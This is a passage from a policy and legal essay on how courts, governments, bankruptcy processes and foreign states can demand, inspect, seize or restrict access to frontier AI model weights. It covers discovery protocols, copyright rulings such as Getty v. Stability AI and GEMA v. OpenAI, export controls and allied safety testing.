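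| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission, through its AI Office | To check compliance or investigate systemic risk | Independent experts the Commission appoints | The Commission, then the EU courts |
| Audit required by a state | The state, by placing a duty on the developer | An independent check on the developer | The auditor | Usually the courts |

Hegseth wanted the "all lawful uses" term in the Pentagon's proposed contract to cover contractors and subcontractors as well as the department, so Anthropic would have been accepting users it had never dealt with. The European Commission can also bring in outside experts, but only to evaluate the model. Those experts and EU officials must protect the trade secrets they see.

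The right to object is most useful if the developer can use it before giving access. Under the Defense Production Act, a company that asks Commerce to change an order must normally keep complying while it waits, and a person who wilfully disobeys faces up to a year in prison. A provider that thinks an Article 92 request is unlawful can refuse, keep the model closed, and contest the fine before the EU courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. This lets a stubborn developer delay an urgent inspection. But when a demand includes a copy of the weights, a delay long enough for a judge to read the papers seems a minor drawback.

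## What a court can order

Judges can protect developers from governments. They can also make a company open its systems to an opponent in a lawsuit, allow police to copy its files, approve the sale of its assets or order it to destroy a product. Each of these powers could apply to model weights.

A court can act only when somebody brings it a dispute or an application. Its order binds the parties and people working with them, the judge normally gives reasons, and the losing side can usually appeal. Anthropic had no court order, judge's reasons or chance to appeal to a higher court when it received Commerce's letter, and Legion LegalTech's suit ended before a judge could issue a reasoned order.

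The people a leaked model might harm are not parties to a copyright case, so a judge may never hear from them. Judges also often sign terms that the two sides' lawyers have negotiated, and those terms reflect the litigants' concerns.

### Inspecting a developer's secrets

During discovery, the pretrial stage of a US civil case, each side can demand information from the other. Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the information must be relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. The rules let a party inspect, copy, test or sample the other side's electronic files. If the files are secret, the court issues a protective order that limits who may see them and what those people may do.

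The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Proposed Modified Stipulated Protective Order* (2025), which a magistrate judge signed that March, governs the Authors Guild's copyright case against OpenAI and Microsoft. Its rules for source code work like this:

1. The authors' lawyers choose up to three outside experts. They check that none has worked for or advised a company that sells AI, and each expert signs a confidentiality agreement. If an expert fails the check, the lawyers must name that person to OpenAI, which has ten days to object.
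2. The lawyers give OpenAI five business days' notice of a visit and the names of the visitors.
3. OpenAI loads the code onto a computer with no network connection, normally at its own offices or its lawyers'. Visitors leave their phones, cameras and drives outside.
4. The visitors may search the code and take notes, but may not copy a line of it. OpenAI may watch from outside the room.
5. The visitors may request a reasonable number of printouts, with no more than 50 consecutive pages of code. OpenAI supplies paper copies within five business days or objects.
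6. Within 60 days of the end of the case, everyone returns or destroys the material and certifies this in writing. Anyone who wilfully breaks the order risks punishment for contempt of court.

Lawyers took most of this from older software cases and adapted it to training data. Sterne Kessler's *Discovery of training data in AI litigation* describes a protocol that OpenAI introduced in *Tremblay v. OpenAI* in 2024 and litigants in other cases have borrowed. The authors and Anthropic proposed similar rules for *Bartz* in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Training Data and Source Code Inspection* (2025). Visitors would show photo identification and sign a log when they entered and left. They would save the extracts they wanted in a "Print Request" folder, and Anthropic would release the extracts or object.

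The developer sets up the room and the computer, so it keeps much practical control over the inspection. Authors suing Nvidia complained that its isolated system made the training data infeasible to search, according to Piracy Monitor's *Judge admonishes nVidia of dragging its feet in infringement lawsuit*. In April 2026 the judge gave Nvidia about a month to produce information on the data sets in dispute.

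Developers can also object to a particular expert. A group of artists suing Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, wanted to show confidential material to Ben Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago. Zhao had led work on Glaze and Nightshade, tools that alter pictures so that AI models learn the wrong things from them. Magistrate Judge Lisa Cisneros of the US District Court for the Northern District of California weighed the risk of harm against the artists' need for Zhao in particular, and ruled for the defendants in her *Order Granting Defendants’ Request Regarding Disclosure to Dr. Zhao* (2025). She thought that the artists could find another qualified expert and that what Zhao learned could influence his later work, though she did not suggest that he would misuse the material on purpose. A district judge upheld her decision seven weeks later in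 an *Order Denying Relief from Pretrial Order of Magistrate Judge* (2025).

This reasoning could exclude many of the people best able to examine a frontier model, because safety researchers often specialise in making models fail. Judge Cisneros ruled against Zhao despite accepting that the pool of experts was small, so arguing that they have few substitutes may not help these researchers.

### How close courts have come to ordering disclosure of weights

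No court appears to have ordered a frontier developer to hand its weights to an opponent, but courts have ordered OpenAI to disclose a great deal of other material. In January 2026 a district judge upheld an order requiring it to produce 20 million anonymised ChatGPT logs, as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026). Two months later the magistrate judge added 88 million logs from before OpenAI installed a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

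The closest a court has come to ordering the production of model weights was in *Disney v. Midjourney* in June 2026. Midjourney, the AI company, had sought information on how the film studios suing it used generative AI. The order, quoted in Tushnet (2026), *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used*, required the studios to produce documents "sufficient to show" how they had developed or trained certain consumer image and video tools, "including training datasets, datasources, or model weights". A studio could perhaps comply by producing records that describe the weights, without handing over the weights themselves.

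Litigants have obtained some model weights through discovery. Piracy Monitor quotes a court filing in which authors suing Nvidia say the company produced "some model checkpoints", copies of a model's weights saved during or after training. The filing does not show that a judge ordered this, and the Nvidia models in that case were not frontier models.

One judge's reasons for refusing to order the disclosure of source code would apply at least as strongly to weights. In *X Corp. v. Apple*, Elon Musk's companies claimed that Apple and OpenAI had unlawfully kept the companies' chatbot, Grok, out of the iPhone's operating system. They sought OpenAI's source code to prove that Apple could have integrated several chatbots. Magistrate Judge Hal Ray of the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas found the code irrelevant to that question in his *Order* (2026). He added that a party seeking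 such sensitive material must first try to get the information another way. OpenAI had already supplied documents about its interfaces and offered not to argue that its code made integration infeasible.

Authors who want to prove that a model memorised their books have a stronger argument that the weights are relevant. But they need to run the model, because they would learn little from reading the weights themselves. They could query it on OpenAI's machines with its filters off and look at log-probabilities, which is roughly the AL2 access that evaluators want. A full copy would add little unless the authors had reason to think OpenAI was tampering with the replies. Even then, a judge could instead have a neutral expert check that the test machine was running the right model.

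### Warrants and production orders

Criminal investigators can ask a court for access. A US search warrant requires them to show probable cause to believe that they will find evidence of a crime in a particular place, and the warrant must describe what they may seize. The judge normally hears only from the investigators, and the target learns of the warrant when the investigators arrive. A subpoena or production order instead requires whoever holds the material to supply it by a deadline, which usually leaves time to object.

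If prosecutors suspected an employee of copying weights to sell, the weights could be evidence, and investigators might find a full copy on the suspect's laptop. Civil judges can order similar searches. *Ex-XAI Engineer Who Joined OpenAI Must Hand Over Devices* (Konnath, 2025) reports that a California judge made a former xAI engineer give up personal devices for forensic examination in a trade-secret case.

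Investigators may not need to approach the developer to get model weights. The US Stored Communications Act lets them use a warrant to get a customer's files from a cloud company, and since 2018 this has included files the company controls on servers abroad. A court can also temporarily forbid the company to tell its customer. If the statute covers weights that a developer stores with its cloud host, the developer could lose exclusive possession without knowing it. Encrypting the weights and keeping the keys away from the host would help protect them, but they have to be decrypted somewhere for the model to run.

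A warrant authorises an agency to search for evidence, not to use a model for its own work, and the owner can later ask the court to return the property. But investigators who copy the weights to their own machines control them in practice, which makes it harder to check that they use them only for the permitted purpose. A judge could reasonably ask why they cannot examine the model at the developer's offices. There is no well-known warrant for a frontier model's weights, but courts often seal warrants, so this is weak evidence that nobody has obtained one.

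### Selling an insolvent developer's weights

A developer that cannot pay its debts may lose the power to choose who gets its model. In the United States, managers often stay in charge during a bankruptcy, but a judge can replace them with a trustee. Section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code lets the managers or the trustee sell major assets if creditors have had notice and the judge approves. In Britain, an administrator runs the company in the creditors' interests and can usually sell without asking a court first. Sellers in both countries are under pressure to get the best price, so a company that the developer had turned away as a customer might buy the model outright and write its own usage policy.

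The 2025 bankruptcy sale of 23andMe, a genetic-testing company with the data of about 15 million customers, is a close parallel. The drugmaker Regeneron first won the auction with a bid of $256 million, but after another round of bidding the judge approved a $305 million sale to a nonprofit led by 23andMe's founder. US law provides for a privacy ombudsman when a sale of personal data may conflict with the seller's privacy policy, and one reported on this sale. Bankruptcy law has no similar official to report on whether a buyer can keep a dangerous model secure.

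The US government could stop some buyers. CFIUS, a US committee, reviews foreign acquisitions for security risks, and an export licence requirement could prevent delivery abroad. When the battery maker A123 Systems went bankrupt in 2012, the Chinese company Wanxiang bought most of it, but an American firm bought its military business. These checks would do little about an American buyer with poor security. An auction would also give more outsiders access to the model before any sale, since serious bidders would want to test it.

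A contract requiring a developer to delete its weights if it became insolvent might not prevent this. US bankruptcy law overrides many terms triggered by a bankruptcy, and creditors would object that deletion had destroyed their best asset. The developer could more safely sell or license the weights to a trusted organisation for a fair price while it was still solvent.

No court appears to have approved the sale of a frontier developer's weights in an insolvency. When the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its Anthropic shares in 2024, an Abu Dhabi investment company bought the largest block, but the sale did not include any model weights.

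### Orders to delete a model

Courts can also end access. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has made companies delete models built on improperly obtained data. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, agreed in 2021 to delete facial-recognition models it had developed from users' pictures. WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed in 2022 to destroy algorithms built on children's data. The FTC's 2023 order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid required it to delete algorithms derived from customers' facial images and to tell third parties to do the same.

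The FTC is an agency, but courts can review and enforce its orders. All three companies settled, so no judge had to decide whether the FTC could force an unwilling company to delete a model. Their models were also narrow products built on an identifiable set of data. A frontier model serves millions of people who did nothing wrong, and only a tiny share of its training data may be unlawful. A judge could instead order the developer to pay, filter the model's replies or retrain it without the disputed data.

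Copyright law allows stronger orders. US courts may order the destruction "or other reasonable disposition" of infringing copies. UK courts can order a business to deliver an infringing copy to the copyright owner and then let the owner keep it. German law lets the owner ask for infringing copies in return for reasonable payment, unless this would be disproportionate. These rules were written with books and records in mind, but a rights holder could use them to argue for receiving a model's weights. The argument works only if the weights are themselves a copy of the protected work.

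### Whether weights contain copies

Two European courts ruled opposite ways on that point within a week of each other in November 2025. In London, the photo agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion. In Munich, GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had sued OpenAI over song lyrics.

| | Getty Images v. Stability AI, London | GEMA v. OpenAI, Munich |
|---|---|---|
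| Date | 4 November 2025 | 11 November 2025 |
| Do the weights contain copies? | No, they never contained or stored any | Yes, if the model has memorised the work |
| Result | Getty lost its claim that the model was an infringing copy | GEMA won an injunction, information and damages in principle |
| Appeal | The judge gave Getty permission | OpenAI announced an appeal |

Getty could not pursue the training in London because it had happened elsewhere, so it argued that Stability had imported an infringing copy, the weights, into the UK. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith found that training on the photographs changes the weights, but that the finished model "does not store any of those Copyright Works" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). She accepted that weights could count as an "article" under the statute even though they are intangible, but ruled that an article that has never held a copy is not an infringing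 copy. Adde (2026), in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, notes that she reached this conclusion on the evidence before her.

In its claim against OpenAI, GEMA argued that simple questions made the chatbot reproduce large parts of nine authors' lyrics word for word, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). The court accepted that the lyrics were in the model, even though OpenAI stored them as probability values. Meese's *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* (2025) explains that the court applied an exception for text and data mining to the preparation of the training data, but not to the training itself.

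Differences in the evidence explain part of the disagreement, and a London judge might rule differently if shown a model that recited a book. But the Munich court was also more willing to treat model weights as a copy, and it is not yet clear which view will prevail. Getty had until 3 February 2026 to file its appeal, according to CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, and the Court of Appeal does not appear to have ruled. Härting's *GEMA wins against OpenAI* describes the German judgment as not yet binding and calls it surprising that the court did not refer the case to the EU's highest court. Getty is also suing Stability in California over the training, and most of that case survived a motion to dismiss in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getty’s AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability’s Bid for Dismissal* (2026).

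Under the London view, a copyright owner might win damages in the country where the unlawful training took place, but would have no copy of its work to seize in Britain. Under the Munich view, each stored copy of the model may infringe, so filtering the model's replies would not be enough. The Munich injunction covers storing the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany. OpenAI might comply by retraining the model to remove the lyrics or by serving users in Germany from servers elsewhere, though using servers elsewhere would leave the lyrics in the model.

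If Getty won its appeal, the ruling might affect published models most. Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that Stability imports weights into the UK only for the downloadable version, while the web version runs on servers abroad and would presumably fall outside the ruling. Developers would then have a reason to withhold their weights and offer only hosted access.

GEMA asked for an injunction, information and damages, none of which would give it the model. In its original 2023 complaint, The New York Times asked for the destruction of every GPT model and training set that includes its articles. US judges can choose whether to order this, and the effect on the models' other users would weigh heavily against it. In the *Bartz* settlement, Anthropic agreed to destroy its pirated book files, but its models stayed in use.

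### Whether a judge can weigh the security risk

Discovery rules protect a company's secrets better than they protect the public. The order in the Authors Guild case restricts material whose disclosure would hurt the interests of the party producing it or of someone to whom that party owes confidentiality. Hospital patients who might suffer from a cyberattack are in neither group. A judge could still count the danger to them as a burden of disclosure, but someone would have to raise it. The developer is the obvious party to do so, and the judge might wonder whether the developer was exaggerating the danger to hide embarrassing evidence.

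When a California court ordered OpenAI to produce training data in *Tremblay*, it also made the parties write a security protocol to protect the data from cyber breaches, and kept the protocol secret (Debevoise, *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up*, 2025). Judges can also hear sensitive evidence in private and appoint a neutral expert. If a model has dangerous abilities, it would probably be best for the expert to run the tests both sides want and report only the results. This costs money and gives the plaintiffs less freedom to follow up on a surprising result, but it avoids creating another copy of the model.

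Judges are more cautious when the government makes the security judgement. In a chip-smuggling prosecution in Houston, Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered the Justice Department to produce White House records on China policy, but withdrew the order in June 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). The D.C. Circuit also deferred to the Pentagon over Anthropic's supply-chain designation. If officials told a judge that releasing a model to an expert would endanger national security, the judge would have limited ability to check the claim and good reason not to take the risk.

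### When secrecy fails or an export rule applies

Protective orders work reasonably well because lawyers and experts who break them risk their careers. If someone leaks protected material, the New York order requires the recipient to notify the owner and try to retrieve every copy. Those steps may be enough for 50 pages of code, but they would not recover leaked weights, as Meta found with LLaMA.

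Accidents are more likely than theft. In *Capconvert v. Brown*, a court had barred a former employee and his new company from using AI tools built with his old employer's information. Faegre Drinker's *Defendants’ AI Agent’s Actions Expose Them to Sanctions* (2026) reports that they broke the order by leaving AI agents running. The judge rejected the former employee's attempt to separate his conduct from the agents'. Anyone who receives a model under a court order therefore needs to know which automated systems can access it.

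A court can also order a developer to give material from one case to its opponents in another. In May 2026 the New York court ordered OpenAI to give its opponents in the copyright suits testimony from its separate case against Musk, as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026). A developer that lets one opponent test a model could therefore face requests from others for the results.

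Export controls are harder to deal with, because an order to disclose something is not an export licence. Under the proposed *Bartz* protocol, an expert could use a passport from any country as identification. If a control like the June 2026 letter covered the model, letting a Canadian expert query it in San Francisco could be a deemed export. The parties would then have to choose an American expert, apply to BIS for a licence or ask the judge to wait. The Northern District of California's model protective order has an optional clause for export-controlled material, which requires the producing party to identify the controlled data and the receiving party to comply with the law. The Authors Guild order has no such clause.

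If a German court ordered OpenAI to deliver weights to GEMA and the US government refused a licence to export them, OpenAI would have to disobey one of them. The US Supreme Court faced the reverse situation in *Aérospatiale* (1987), where French law restricted disclosure to American litigants. It held that the foreign law did not automatically excuse a party from discovery and told judges to weigh the interests of both countries. A German judge might reason similarly and fine OpenAI for refusing. But the weights would still be on servers in the United States, and OpenAI would probably pay the fine because the US government can do it more harm.

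## Access for other states and claims by other states

Few developers will face conflicting demands from a German court and an American licensing office, but every frontier developer has one home government and many foreign governments that want to use its models, test them before release, or keep authority over copies on their own territory. An American developer can legally agree to most requests from friendly governments without asking the US government, but in the autumn of 2026 the leading developers seem to have waited for it anyway.

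### Whether the developer or its government can act alone

An American developer needs a licence to serve a foreign government only if a specific rule covers the model, the recipient or the use. For example, sanctions bar almost all dealings with North Korea, and the export rule on military intelligence applies to China and Russia. After Commerce lifted its controls on Fable and Mythos, no published rule singled out British or Japanese agencies that wanted to query them. Since then, any American veto over such access has depended on informal requests like the one OpenAI received about GPT-5.6.

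The home government has more trouble acting without the developer. It could try to use the Defense Production Act, whose definition of national defence includes military and critical-infrastructure assistance to foreign nations. In principle, a president could therefore order a developer to serve an ally's air force before its commercial customers. An order to give the ally a copy of the weights would face the same objections as an order to give one to the Pentagon, and a foreign state would then hold the copy.

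An agency that already runs a model on its own systems, as the Pentagon does with Claude, could let an allied officer use it, and the developer might never find out. The contract might forbid this, but the officer would see only the model's answers. Copying the weights for the ally would be more serious. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority.

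### Retransfer consent for arms and nuclear material

A supplier state often wants a say in what happens to an item after delivery. Under the US Arms Export Control Act, a country that buys weapons from the American government must agree not to pass them on, or use them for a new purpose, without the president's consent. The buyer must also protect them about as well as the United States would. The president may consent to a transfer only if the United States would itself supply the new recipient. When a company sells the weapons directly, the State Department has to approve any later transfer in writing, even if the manufacturer has agreed to it.

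Other suppliers have similar rules. In January 2023 Poland asked Germany for permission to send German-made Leopard 2 tanks to Ukraine, and Germany agreed. The year before, Switzerland had refused to let Germany pass on Swiss-made ammunition for anti-aircraft guns. Germany had bought the ammunition and had it in its own depots, but it kept its promise not to re-export it without Swiss consent.

People who wilfully break the American rules can be imprisoned for up to 20 years, and a state that breaks them may lose further supplies. After Turkey used American weapons in its 1974 invasion of Cyprus, Congress imposed an arms embargo on Turkey that lasted about three years.

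Civil nuclear agreements go further. Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act requires the partner country to get American consent before it passes on nuclear material, enriches it, or reprocesses used fuel to extract plutonium. The consent rights also cover material the partner produces with American supplies, such as plutonium from an American-supplied reactor. If the partner explodes a nuclear device or breaks off international safeguards, the United States can demand its material and equipment back, and American law normally ends nuclear exports to that country.

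| | US arms | US civil nuclear supplies | A copy of model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must agree to a transfer | The US government | The US government | The developer, under its contract; the US government if a rule or agreement requires it |
| What else may need consent | A new use | Enrichment, reprocessing, some storage | Fine-tuning, distillation or hosting, if the agreement lists them |
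| How the supplier checks | Serial numbers and inspections | Weighing, seals, cameras and international inspectors | Logs and audits, which can miss a hidden copy |
| What a state that breaks its promise loses | Further supplies | Further supplies and the material itself | Later models |

### Where copying breaks the comparison

Much of this also applies to model weights. An ally could promise not to pass a model on, not to fine-tune it without approval, and to guard it as carefully as the developer does. The nuclear rule on derived material is particularly useful, because a model distilled from another model's replies can have many of the same abilities. A promise that covered only the original file would be easy to evade. The parties would still have to agree on how much distillation makes a new model count as derived, and distillation is harder to measure than plutonium.

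The threat to withhold later supplies may work better for models than for tanks. An army can use a tank for decades, but a frontier model falls behind within a year or so, so an ally that leaked this year's model would lose a good deal if it were denied the next one.

The comparison fails on verification. A nuclear inspector can notice that a kilogram of plutonium is missing, but copying a file leaves the original in place. A right to demand the weights back therefore gives little protection, since returning them does not prove that no other copy exists. A developer could make tiny, unique changes to each recipient's copy, but these would identify the source of a leak only after it had happened. A single breach also does far more damage than Poland passing on a tank, because one leaked copy of a model can be duplicated for users anywhere in the world.

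Retransfer consent is easiest to enforce when the recipient has no weights to pass on. An institute that queries a model on the developer's servers can share its login or its findings. The developer may notice a shared login and can cancel it. Findings need a separate rule, because a list of ways to defeat a model's safeguards is itself dangerous. But the rule should not make an institute wait for American consent before warning another ally about an attack in progress.

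A promise from an allied government is weak protection once it has a full copy of the weights. The supplier would do better to refuse to send a copy if it could not tolerate the model becoming public. It could instead send encrypted weights that run only on approved machines, with a key that the supplier controls. This would make leaks less likely, but the ally would again depend on a service that the supplier could switch off.

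### British tests of American models

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has no legal right to test American models. It relies on voluntary agreements with the developers, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The memoranda that OpenAI and Anthropic signed with AISI's US counterpart in 2024 were not legally binding, Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, and the US institute planned to collaborate with AISI on feedback to the developers. The US institute has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports.

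By September 2025, Anthropic had voluntarily given government researchers models at several stages of development, versions it did not offer the public, and data from its classifiers. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the researchers' findings led Anthropic to change its defences.

The two institutes published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot was due to finish releasing the weights. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), two researchers at the University of Surrey, summarise the results in *Sovereign by necessity*. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. The testers ran the American models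 with their safeguards disabled, which presumably required the developers' help.

This cooperation faltered on 1 September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, wrote to a parliamentary committee that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had the model. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes the letter.

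Later that month, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from AISI until American officials had tested them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* says a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that a senior US official, asked why, replied, "Because they're American companies", and called this the policy for every new frontier model.

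On that description, the White House wanted to review first and was not refusing Britain access altogether. But the reviewer decides when the review is over, so it can block access indefinitely by not ending the review.

On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would again be able to test the latest models before release. It was already testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan had lobbied for the change and said a recent summit with King Charles had helped the talks, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. When a reporter asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

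Britain's access has lasted so far. On 1 December AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both solved its hardest simulated cyberattack, again without the usual safeguards. The exercise took five months to build, and GPT-6.2 Astra finished it in just over five hours, according to *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* in The Straits Times. These are in-depth tests of a very recent model, so a foreign institute can clearly still get serious access. But Britain regained that access by lobbying, and a country with less influence in Washington might not have succeeded.

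### The EU's requests and the unpublished framework

The European Union's negotiations over Mythos covered both its access to the model and Anthropic's access to European systems. In June the parties were still discussing how much access Anthropic would have to those systems while ENISA used the model, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*. A cybersecurity agency has good reason to worry about this, because if it uses a hosted model to look for flaws in its own networks, the developer's servers receive a description of those flaws.

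ENISA seems to have gained access to OpenAI's models more easily than to Anthropic's. A Commission spokesman said in September that the agency had already had access to OpenAI's most advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra, as Sfrijan (2026) reports in *UE obține acces la Mythos 5*. Both companies are American, so US restrictions cannot fully explain why Anthropic took longer. The type of body asking for access may also matter. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* says that developers are reluctant to give access to the EU's AI Office because it is a regulator. AISI and ENISA can't fine a developer over what they find in its model, so developers are more willing to give them access.

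Washington's role has grown, and in July a South Korean official told MLex that US influence over model releases had caused unease among the leading national AI safety institutes.

It is unclear whether the White House's unpublished framework restricts sharing with foreign governments. The June executive order lets the government help choose the "trusted partners" that get a model early. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify, and the EU declined to comment. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework calls for high-security storage and detailed logs of who uses a model. An allied institute could meet both conditions and still be ineligible if only American bodies qualify.

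The actions of American officials are better evidence than these reports. American officials wanted to test models before Britain did, and Britain later got access through talks between governments. Neither fact shows that the framework contains such a rule. RUSI argues that governments can have good reasons to seek access but should use published criteria, as the EU does.

### Weights in a data centre abroad

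A state that hosts a model can stop it fairly easily but may struggle to take it. Suppose an American developer serves its European customers from a data centre near Frankfurt, with the weights on machines there. A German judge can issue a search warrant or forbid the developer to run the model, as the Munich court did for storing song lyrics, and police can enter and switch off the servers. But if the weights are encrypted and the keys are in California, police who seize the machines may end up with files they cannot use. The model is more exposed while it is running and the weights are unencrypted.

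The United States has power over the company, so it can order the developer to withdraw the model and punish the executives in California if they refuse. The developer can probably delete the weights remotely within minutes, before the German government knows about the order. If the weights were a controlled item, sending them to Frankfurt could also have required an export licence. US rules exempt some files that stay encrypted from end to end, but a developer that decrypts the weights in Germany to run them could not safely rely on this exemption.

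A company can promise to resist its own government. RUSI mentions Microsoft's 2025 pledge to Europe to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its operations there. Microsoft also promised to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland and to give European partners the legal right to use it if necessary. A developer could do something similar with its weights. This would protect the partners better than a promise to sue, because they could keep running the model if Microsoft or the developer lost in court, but the US government might well treat the backup as an export.

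Under the US CLOUD Act, American warrants cover files that a cloud company keeps abroad. Congress passed the Act in 2018, after Microsoft had refused to hand over emails stored in Dublin. It requires communications and cloud companies under US jurisdiction to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they keep it.

US criminal investigators might therefore obtain a copy of weights that a French developer stored with an American cloud company in Paris. Keeping the encryption keys to itself would give the developer the same partial protection as in Frankfurt. The cloud company could also ask a US judge to set aside a demand that conflicted with certain foreign laws, but only if the foreign country has an agreement with the United States under the Act. The Act does not let the US government take over the French company's service.

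Britain and Australia have agreements with the United States that let their investigators send orders directly to American providers in serious criminal cases, but the orders may not target Americans or people in the United States. The British agreement would therefore not help a British agency obtain an American developer's weights.

### Data embassies

Some host states have agreed to give up part of their power over a site. Since 2017 Luxembourg has had an agreement with Estonia over a data centre that holds copies of essential Estonian government databases. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the Estonian premises without Estonia's consent, and its police and courts may not search or seize anything there. People call such a site a data embassy, but ordinary diplomatic law does not automatically protect it, so the two countries had to write the immunities into their agreement.

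Estonia wanted its government to keep working through an attack or invasion. A state could store an open-weight model in the same way, with enough hardware to run it, and keep its own law in force at the storage site.

Other versions are open to companies. Under a Bahraini law of 2018, data that certain foreign customers keep in the country can remain subject to their home country's law, and Saudi Arabia published a draft law with comparable arrangements in 2025. An American developer might want such terms before it sent weights to the Gulf. The host would gain a data centre but lose the legal power to inspect or seize the model inside, while the US government kept its power over the company. A host that wants secure access should therefore ask for a right to continued service in return for the exemption.

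Even when a site is exempt from local law, the host state still controls its electricity supply and physical access to it. If the host broke the agreement, the developer would have a diplomatic complaint and perhaps a claim for compensation. Estonia chose a close ally as its host, and a developer would be wise to do the same for weights whose loss would seriously harm it.

### What Chinese law allows the state to demand

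China has the other large group of frontier developers, and Chinese law gives the state broad claims on them. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with law. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for that help. Both articles are broad enough to cover a request for model weights, though neither mentions them.

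There is disagreement about how much the law compels. Chinese officials point out that it also protects the lawful rights of organisations, and some scholars think foreign critics read Article 7 in isolation. The critics answer that a company in China has no independent court in which to resist a security agency, so a careful reading of the text will not help it much. They seem right about the company's practical position, but that does not mean agencies routinely demand weights, and there is no well-known case of one doing so.

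China's Data Security Law of 2021 makes a conflict with United States law likely. Companies must cooperate when Chinese security agencies lawfully seek data, but they may not give data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement body without Chinese government approval. A cloud company that received a CLOUD Act order for weights stored in Shanghai might have to break one country's law to obey the other's.

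China's commerce ministry also keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. For a technology that needs a licence, the exporter must get preliminary approval before serious negotiations and the licence itself after signing the contract. In 2020 the ministry added several AI technologies to the catalogue, including systems that recommend content to individual users, which gave the government a say over any sale of TikTok's algorithm.

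Beijing has nonetheless let companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba publish the weights of very capable models. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that Beijing could restrict future models, for instance if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. A government that had already downloaded a model would then keep it but would not get the next one.

Possessing the weights also limits the effect of China's cooperation duties. Chinese agencies may be able to read questions that a foreign ministry sends to a model hosted in China, but if the ministry runs the published weights on its own isolated servers, the questions stay there. The ministry should still test the model for hidden flaws. In a letter to US officials discussed by Woodward and Rogoyski, the Little Tech Association similarly argues for stricter rules on models under continuing foreign control than on public weights hosted domestically.

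### The dependent states' complaint

The complaint after June 2026 concerned dependence on other countries as well as the loss of two models for eighteen days. Woodward and Rogoyski call countries without frontier developers "dependent states" and report that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. British and French users had done nothing to prompt the American order and could not appeal against it.

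Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the June letter also cut off cyber defenders in partner countries. Attackers could meanwhile use open-weight models, or closed ones through ordinary commercial accounts. Woodward and Rogoyski fear that a state could lose the best tools for defence while its enemies kept something nearly as good for attack.

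They also object that a supplier can restore access selectively. The United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for a partnership on AI. An ally that wants a reliable supply of models may have to make similar concessions on matters largely unrelated to AI safety.

The complaint can be overstated. Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that they are generalising from one episode, and that poor basic security still explains most successful break-ins. They think a small country would almost certainly get more protection today by spending money on patching and passwords than on training a model. But a government can cope with losing a chatbot more easily than with losing a security tool it has built its defences around, and dependence on such tools is growing.

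### Four remedies and what they would cost

Woodward and Rogoyski don't think most countries can solve the problem by training frontier models of their own. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws roughly 25 to 35 times as much. They recommend several cheaper measures, which cover different parts of the risk.

Under negotiated guarantees, dependent states would ask for published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exceptions for allies and remedies if the supplier breaks the agreement. This is the only one of the four options that could secure access to the best models. It is also the hardest to enforce, because a supplier that believes it faces an emergency will be tempted to break its commitments. A guarantee would be more credible if breaking it would hurt the supplier. The Netherlands and Taiwan have some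 leverage through their chip industries, but many countries have little to offer.

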